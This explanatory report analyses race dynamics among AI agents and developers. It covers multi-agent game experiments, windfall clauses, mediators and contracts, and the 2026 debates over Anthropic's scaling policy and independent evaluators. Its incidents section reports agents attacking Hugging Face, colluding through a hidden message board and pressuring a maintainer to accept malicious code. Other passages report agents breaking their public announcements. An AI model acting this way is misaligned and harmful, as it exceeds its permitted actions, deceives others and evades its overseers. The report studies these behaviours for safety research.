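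A simple example shows how a group of agents can develop a preference that its members lacked at the start, or reverse one they had. Suppose an agent with no memories picks words A and B equally often, but picks A 60 per cent of the time after seeing a mixture of both. A becomes more common once the agents have mixed memories, even though none of them started with a preference. If new agents slightly prefer B instead, a small group may quickly settle on B by chance, but a large group stays mixed for longer, so A has time to take over.

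Larger groups were also more predictable. GPT-4o groups choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 59.9 per cent of runs with three agents, 72.0 per cent with ten, 98.1 per cent with 100 and practically all runs with 1,000. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the pair of words.

Flint and colleagues compared these groups with simple programs whose preference never changes. Those programs also amplify a preference as the group grows, so amplification doesn't require a language model. They don't create or reverse a preference, but a program that followed the 60 per cent rule above would do both. The cause may therefore be a dependence on past events, which people could have too. People have played naming games in other experiments, but Flint and colleagues didn't test people on these words.

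To avoid refusals, the prompt also asked the model to predict what "Player 1" would choose. The results may therefore partly reflect the models' predictions about people.

In a naming game, every player gains by matching and neither word is worse for anyone, so it isn't a race. But if a group had to settle on cautious or reckless habits in the same way, testing one agent, or even ten, might not predict what a thousand would do.

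### From laboratory games to deployed agents

Anderson reviews three recent incidents involving real targets. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and coordinated through a hidden message board. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, copies of Claude Mythos 5 pressured the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code and coordinated across runs that should have been separate. In an earlier case, a hacking group divided a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks for copies of Claude.

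None of these incidents was a race. In the first two, agents that should have worked separately helped one another, and in the third, people directed the agents. The incidents confirm that groups of agents can cause harm outside a game, but they don't show whether deployed agents would arm themselves or cut safety to compete with a rival.

They are more relevant to correlated behaviour. One of the OpenAI agents justified continuing the attack with the words "peers doing it". Anderson concludes that when one copy starts to misbehave in a particular situation, other copies are likely to follow.

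He also explains why the evidence is limited. The agents probably wouldn't have found the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Some may have copied their peers, while others may have reached the same decision alone. OpenAI had also switched off its monitoring for the test and used models that were less likely to refuse. A review of incidents can't give a failure rate, because nobody counts the times agents behaved well.

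The fight between Anthropic's three agents is more closely linked to real use, because Anthropic had already seen similar behaviour in deployed agents, though it doesn't say how often.

The rates from laboratory games probably transfer poorly to deployed agents. A one-sentence persona transformed some models' play in the AI race game, and companies write their own prompts. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Agent Behavioral Science* that an agent's behaviour depends on its memory, tools and surroundings as well as its model. Changes in training could also alter the rates. OpenAI believes its agents deferred to one another partly because it had trained them to work as assistants to other agents.

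Anthropic expects deployed agents to vary more than its test agents did, because they will have different histories and run on different models. That should reduce correlated failures, unless many companies give the same model the same job with similar instructions.

The direction of an effect may transfer better than its size. Adding a third player made none of Chupilkin's four models more peaceful, even though their baselines differed widely. Chupilkin doesn't claim that his results apply to states.

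Developers could check directly by testing a group of agents before deployment and comparing the results with records of what the agents did afterward. Few seem to publish even the pre-deployment results. Anderson found only one test with several agents, Vending Bench Arena, in the safety documents that developers release with their models, apart from some basic tests of Claude Opus 5.

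## What slows or stops a race

If the payoffs cause a race, then changing them, giving players better information, or letting them make binding promises should slow it. If the players themselves cause it, a different model or prompt should help. But a remedy that works is only partial evidence about the cause, because a strong enough instruction can make an agent hold back even when the rules reward racing.

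### Sharing the winner's prize

A company has less reason to cut corners if it also gains from a rival's success. In 2020 O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, a promise by AI developers to donate a large share of any extremely large profits to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds this promise to Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the leader takes only as much care as it can without tempting its closest rival to overtake.

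Suppose, as before, that the leader is ahead by 0.3 and each company considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3. Now suppose the winner must donate half of the prize, and both companies value donated money 60 per cent as much as money they keep. A winner whose AI works gets 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 instead of 1. The loser gets 0.3 instead of nothing, because it values the donations too.

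If the leader raises its safety to 0.48, the rival can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.18:

- Without the clause, the rival expects about 0.18 from overtaking and nothing from staying behind, so it overtakes.
- With the clause, it expects about 0.18 × 0.8 = 0.144 from overtaking and 0.48 × 0.3 = 0.144 from staying behind, so it gains nothing by cutting safety.

The leader can therefore maintain a safety level of 0.48. The general formula for this level is D/(λe), where D is the lead, e is enmity and λ = (1 − τ)/(1 − τw). The share donated is τ, and w is how bad a donation seems, from 0 (as good as keeping the money) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). In the example, w is 0.4.

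| Share of prize donated | Leader's safety | Leader's expected payoff | Rival's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| 80% | 1 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Both companies gain from the clause because a smaller prize that probably survives is worth more than a larger one that probably doesn't. Once the leader takes every precaution, larger donations only cost it money. The required donation can also be too small. If the companies valued donations at only 40 per cent, the leader would be worse off than with no clause unless it had to donate at least 56 per cent of the prize. A leader far enough ahead to take every precaution anyway has no reason to join.

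Companies may find it easier to agree before anyone knows who will lead. Bova and colleagues find that companies are more willing to sign the clause when the race is more dangerous. With the same enmity and a maximum capability of 2, their formula implies that two companies would agree to donate everything if they valued donations at 29 per cent or more, and five companies would agree at 7 per cent or more. The clause would take effect only once every competitor had signed, so no company would give up anything alone.

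Bova and colleagues call the promise credible because companies would rarely want to leave the clause during the race. But a company has more reason to break the promise once it has won. With an 80 per cent clause, the winner gets 0.68 if it pays and 1 if it doesn't. O'Keefe and colleagues warned that such a company might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. Fearon's rising state has the same problem, because it can't commit now to not using its power later.

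### Making restraint conditional

In the example at the start of this report, two firms each earn 3 if both test and 2 if both ship now. If only one ships now, it earns 4 and the other earns nothing. An agreement in principle to test is therefore not enough, because each firm would still earn more by shipping now, whatever the other did.

Verification, such as an inspection, lets each firm see whether the other tested. In a one-off game this changes nothing by itself, because each firm finds out only after it has acted. It helps if a firm finds out in time to respond, for example by cancelling its own test.

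With a conditional commitment, each firm tests only if the other does. Suppose both firms can let a mediator decide for them, under public instructions to test for both if both sign up and to ship at once for a firm that signs up alone. A firm that signs up earns 3 if the other does too and otherwise earns what it would have earned by shipping, so signing up never leaves it worse off than shipping.

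A binding contract changes the payoffs directly. Suppose a firm that ships while its rival tests must pay the rival 2.5. Shipping alone then earns 1.5 and testing alone earns 2.5, so testing is the dominant strategy. Both the mediator and the contract require someone who can check what the firms did and enforce the terms.

In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose that AI developers coordinate a pause if a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. A developer that paused would then have less reason to fear falling behind its rivals.

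### Agents with a mediator or a contract

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave language models several of these tools in the prisoner's dilemma and three related games. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Each model was told to maximise its own points and played against the other models and copies of itself.

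They compared the unchanged games with four mechanisms:

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again with a probability of 80 per cent after each round, and see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** players change partners every round but see their new partner's recent record. In a longer version, they also see the records of that partner's earlier partners.
- **Mediation:** each agent proposes instructions for a mediator, the agents vote, and each then decides whether to delegate its move to the winner.
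- **Contracts:** each agent proposes payments between the players that depend on their moves. The agents vote, and the winning contract applies if they accept it.

The next table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 100 means everyone cooperates. For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues simulated 1,000 steps in which users switched to models that earned more. They couldn't do this for reputation.

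| Mechanism | All models equally common | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 2 |
| Repetition | 59 | 99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32 | – |
| Reputation, longer version | 23 | – |
| Mediation | 70 | 100 |
| Contracts | 80 | 100 |

The models and their selfish instructions stayed the same, so the rise from 7 to 80 is good evidence that the rules caused most of the defection. Willis and colleagues found that copying successful players can spread selfish strategies. In the last column, the same kind of pressure reduced cooperation when the game had no mechanism but raised it when the game had one.

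The large differences between these mechanisms depend partly on how the models used them, as well as on the rules. Tewolde and colleagues prove that every mechanism can support full cooperation in equilibrium, though for the shorter form of reputation the equilibrium is of a weaker kind than for the others. Universal defection is also an equilibrium under all of them. Under reputation, the models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. They also cooperated more when another round was less likely, although a lower chance of another round should have reduced cooperation.

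GPT-4o did particularly poorly with mediation, earning only 24 on average. In some cases it identified delegating as the best move but still chose at random, to "stay unpredictable".

Contracts raised total earnings but could divide them unevenly. Gemini without reasoning averaged 114, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too generous under contracts.

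In these games, the program always enforces the payments and the mediator always follows its instructions. Rival states have no such program, so the results show what enforcement could achieve but not how states could establish it. Tewolde and colleagues also warn that agents could use such mechanisms to collude.

### Promises that nobody enforces

Even without enforcement, agents can announce their intentions. In Chupilkin's game, wars were rarer when agents could post public messages, but most of the wars that remained began before any agent had read a message. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents hear every announcement before they act, which solves this timing problem.

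Groups of five agents, running on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose its move. Afterwards, it rated how much it trusted each of the others.

How often agents broke their word depended heavily on the game. In a game where diners split a bill equally, groups of GPT-5.2 agents acted against their announcements 96.7 per cent of the time. The rate was only 15.3 per cent in a game where the reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, so that misleading the others gains an agent little. Claude's rate ranged from 0 to 61.9 per cent and Llama's from 10.2 to 98.6 per cent. (The paper says that a single model ranged from 0 to 98.6 per cent, but those figures belong to two models.)

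In the games where agents broke the most announcements, over 90 per cent of the breaches were already in the agent's private plan. The prompt may have encouraged this by having each agent state separately what it would do and what it would tell the others. Shi and colleagues also caution that a written plan may not reflect the process that produced the choice.

Agents that broke their announcements didn't always hurt anyone. In the diners' game, Llama agents announced that they would order the expensive dish and then nearly always ordered the cheap one. They averaged 2.99 points a round, just under the 3 that was the most they could all earn together. GPT-5.2 agents ordered the expensive dish and earned 2 each, the equilibrium payoff.

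Announcing plans more honestly didn't necessarily bring restraint either. When Claude and GPT-5.2 played together, both at first promised to order the cheap dish and then ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, both truthfully announced that they would order the expensive dish. Their trust ratings rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5, but they still earned only 2 each.

In mixed groups, the more cooperative model could earn far less than the others. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents earned 0.02 points a round in the diners' game, while the Claude agents earned 2.62 each. Among four GPT-5.2 agents, Llama earned 0.82 and the others 2.37. These gaps lasted all ten rounds but were much smaller in the other games.

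Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treats announcements as commitments while the other two models treat them as non-binding. This explanation fits the all-Llama groups poorly, because their members announced the expensive dish to one another and then ordered the cheap one. Llama may just be more likely to order the cheap dish, whatever the others say. An experiment that varied the announcements while keeping the other agents' moves fixed could distinguish the two explanations.

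### Changing the agent

Different agents can also reach different outcomes under the same rules, as when newer Claude models reached truces in a conflict that older ones had fought out. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) tests changes that a user could make without replacing the model. It partly repeats the war game by Rivera and colleagues, starting from the game's neutral scenario.

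One small model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, played all the countries. Elbaum and Panter chose it as a hard test because it had little training to avoid harmful replies. They ran ten games for each of several versions.

The first change was to the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. The other changes each added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800. One addition summarised research on escalation. Another asked each agent to consider how to pursue its goals without provoking unwanted reactions, and a third asked it to think about ways to de-escalate.

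| Version | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, temperature 1 | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Summary of research | – | 8% |
| Think about goals and reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The countries, their goals and the available actions stayed the same, so the situation didn't make the original scores inevitable. The averages imply about six nuclear actions in the ten original games, and there were none with the de-escalation prompt. Telling the model about escalation had much less effect than telling it to look for a way to de-escalate.

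Scores still rose over the 14 days in every version. On the last day the average was 11.1 with the original settings and 6.5 with the de-escalation prompt. The remaining rise could come from the countries' goals, their reactions to one another, or the model.

Elbaum and Panter's evidence is too narrow to support their conclusion that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Ten games with one small model can't rule out a rare nuclear strike. They also didn't measure, as they acknowledge, whether the countries achieved their goals, so an agent that gave in to every demand would have scored very well.

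More importantly for a race, all eight countries received the new instruction together. If only one government adds a sentence about de-escalation, its rival may take advantage. A useful follow-up would give the instruction to only four of the eight countries.

Better software around a model is another possible remedy. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai et al., 2025) reports on a contest in which 25 teams tried to build cooperative agents. All the agents ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 9B, and the teams could change only the surrounding program, which might store memories, do calculations or reorganise what the model read.

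The agents had to haggle over prices, organise a strike, agree on a pub, play games on a reality show and form an alliance between two villages. They could negotiate, but the contest tested their skill rather than new ways to enforce deals. The final round used situations and partners the teams had not seen.

The agents scored 0.426 on average, where 0 is the lowest possible score and 1 the highest. Only five did significantly better than a baseline "rational agent". Situations that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. Several participants said their agents had done much better in the practice round, so some agents may have been fitted too closely to the practice situations.

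This poor result doesn't prove that contracts work better than improved agents. Gemma 2 is far weaker than most of the models in *CoopEval*, and the two studies used different games and scores. A direct test would compare the best contest agents with plain models when both have the same contract.

### The attempt to pace AI development in 2026

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was usually read as a promise to pause development whether or not the company's rivals did. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic committed to stop developing and deploying models if it could not put adequate protections in place before they reached the next level of capability. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic released a new version without that pledge.

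Anthropic's main justification was a collective action problem. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the new policy's warning that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". A company that paused would be like the firm that tests while its rival ships.

The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders saw the change as a broken commitment and now expect little from such promises. Commenters on the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* disagreed about whether the original pledge had ever meant pausing regardless of what others did. Anthropic's explanation fits the structural account, but a company that simply wanted to move faster would have reason to give the same explanation.

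On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down and promised that Anthropic would give independent evaluators employee-like access. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the same promise about access for his company that day. Because the promises matched, neither company had to accept such scrutiny alone. Evaluators could also reduce the secrecy that makes pacing harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model. However, the promises about access did not commit either company to slowing down.

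President Trump preferred to leave the companies in charge. On 29 September, he presented a document signed by executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), it included a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, but it was voluntary and signalled that the government would not regulate for now. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that Trump praised the executives' "tremendous self-policing" and didn't want to impede an industry that was driving the economy. Critics compared the arrangement to asking the biggest banks to prevent a financial crisis.

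The companies and the evaluators then had to agree on what outsiders could publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publications to protect trade secrets. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions, though it reserved the right to approve new evaluators' reports. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information.

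The evaluator's independence was also in doubt because Anthropic chose a business partner, Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator and paid for the work. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators opposed such commercial ties.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that their access fell short of what Altman had promised. Apollo's team of six would spend four months inside the company. OpenAI could ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

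Earlier that month, METR had published a separate review of Anthropic's internal data. It found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Amodei made his call while the review was under way, so we can't use it to judge whether the call had any effect. But the review does show that an outsider with access can measure a company's pace, which rivals would need to know before they could base their own restraint on that pace.

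Checking whether a model is safe is harder. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of control over AI, told NPR that test results may reveal little about how a model behaves in other settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that tests are less accurate for several interacting agents than for a single model. An agreement to pause after a failed test would depend on the results of these tests.
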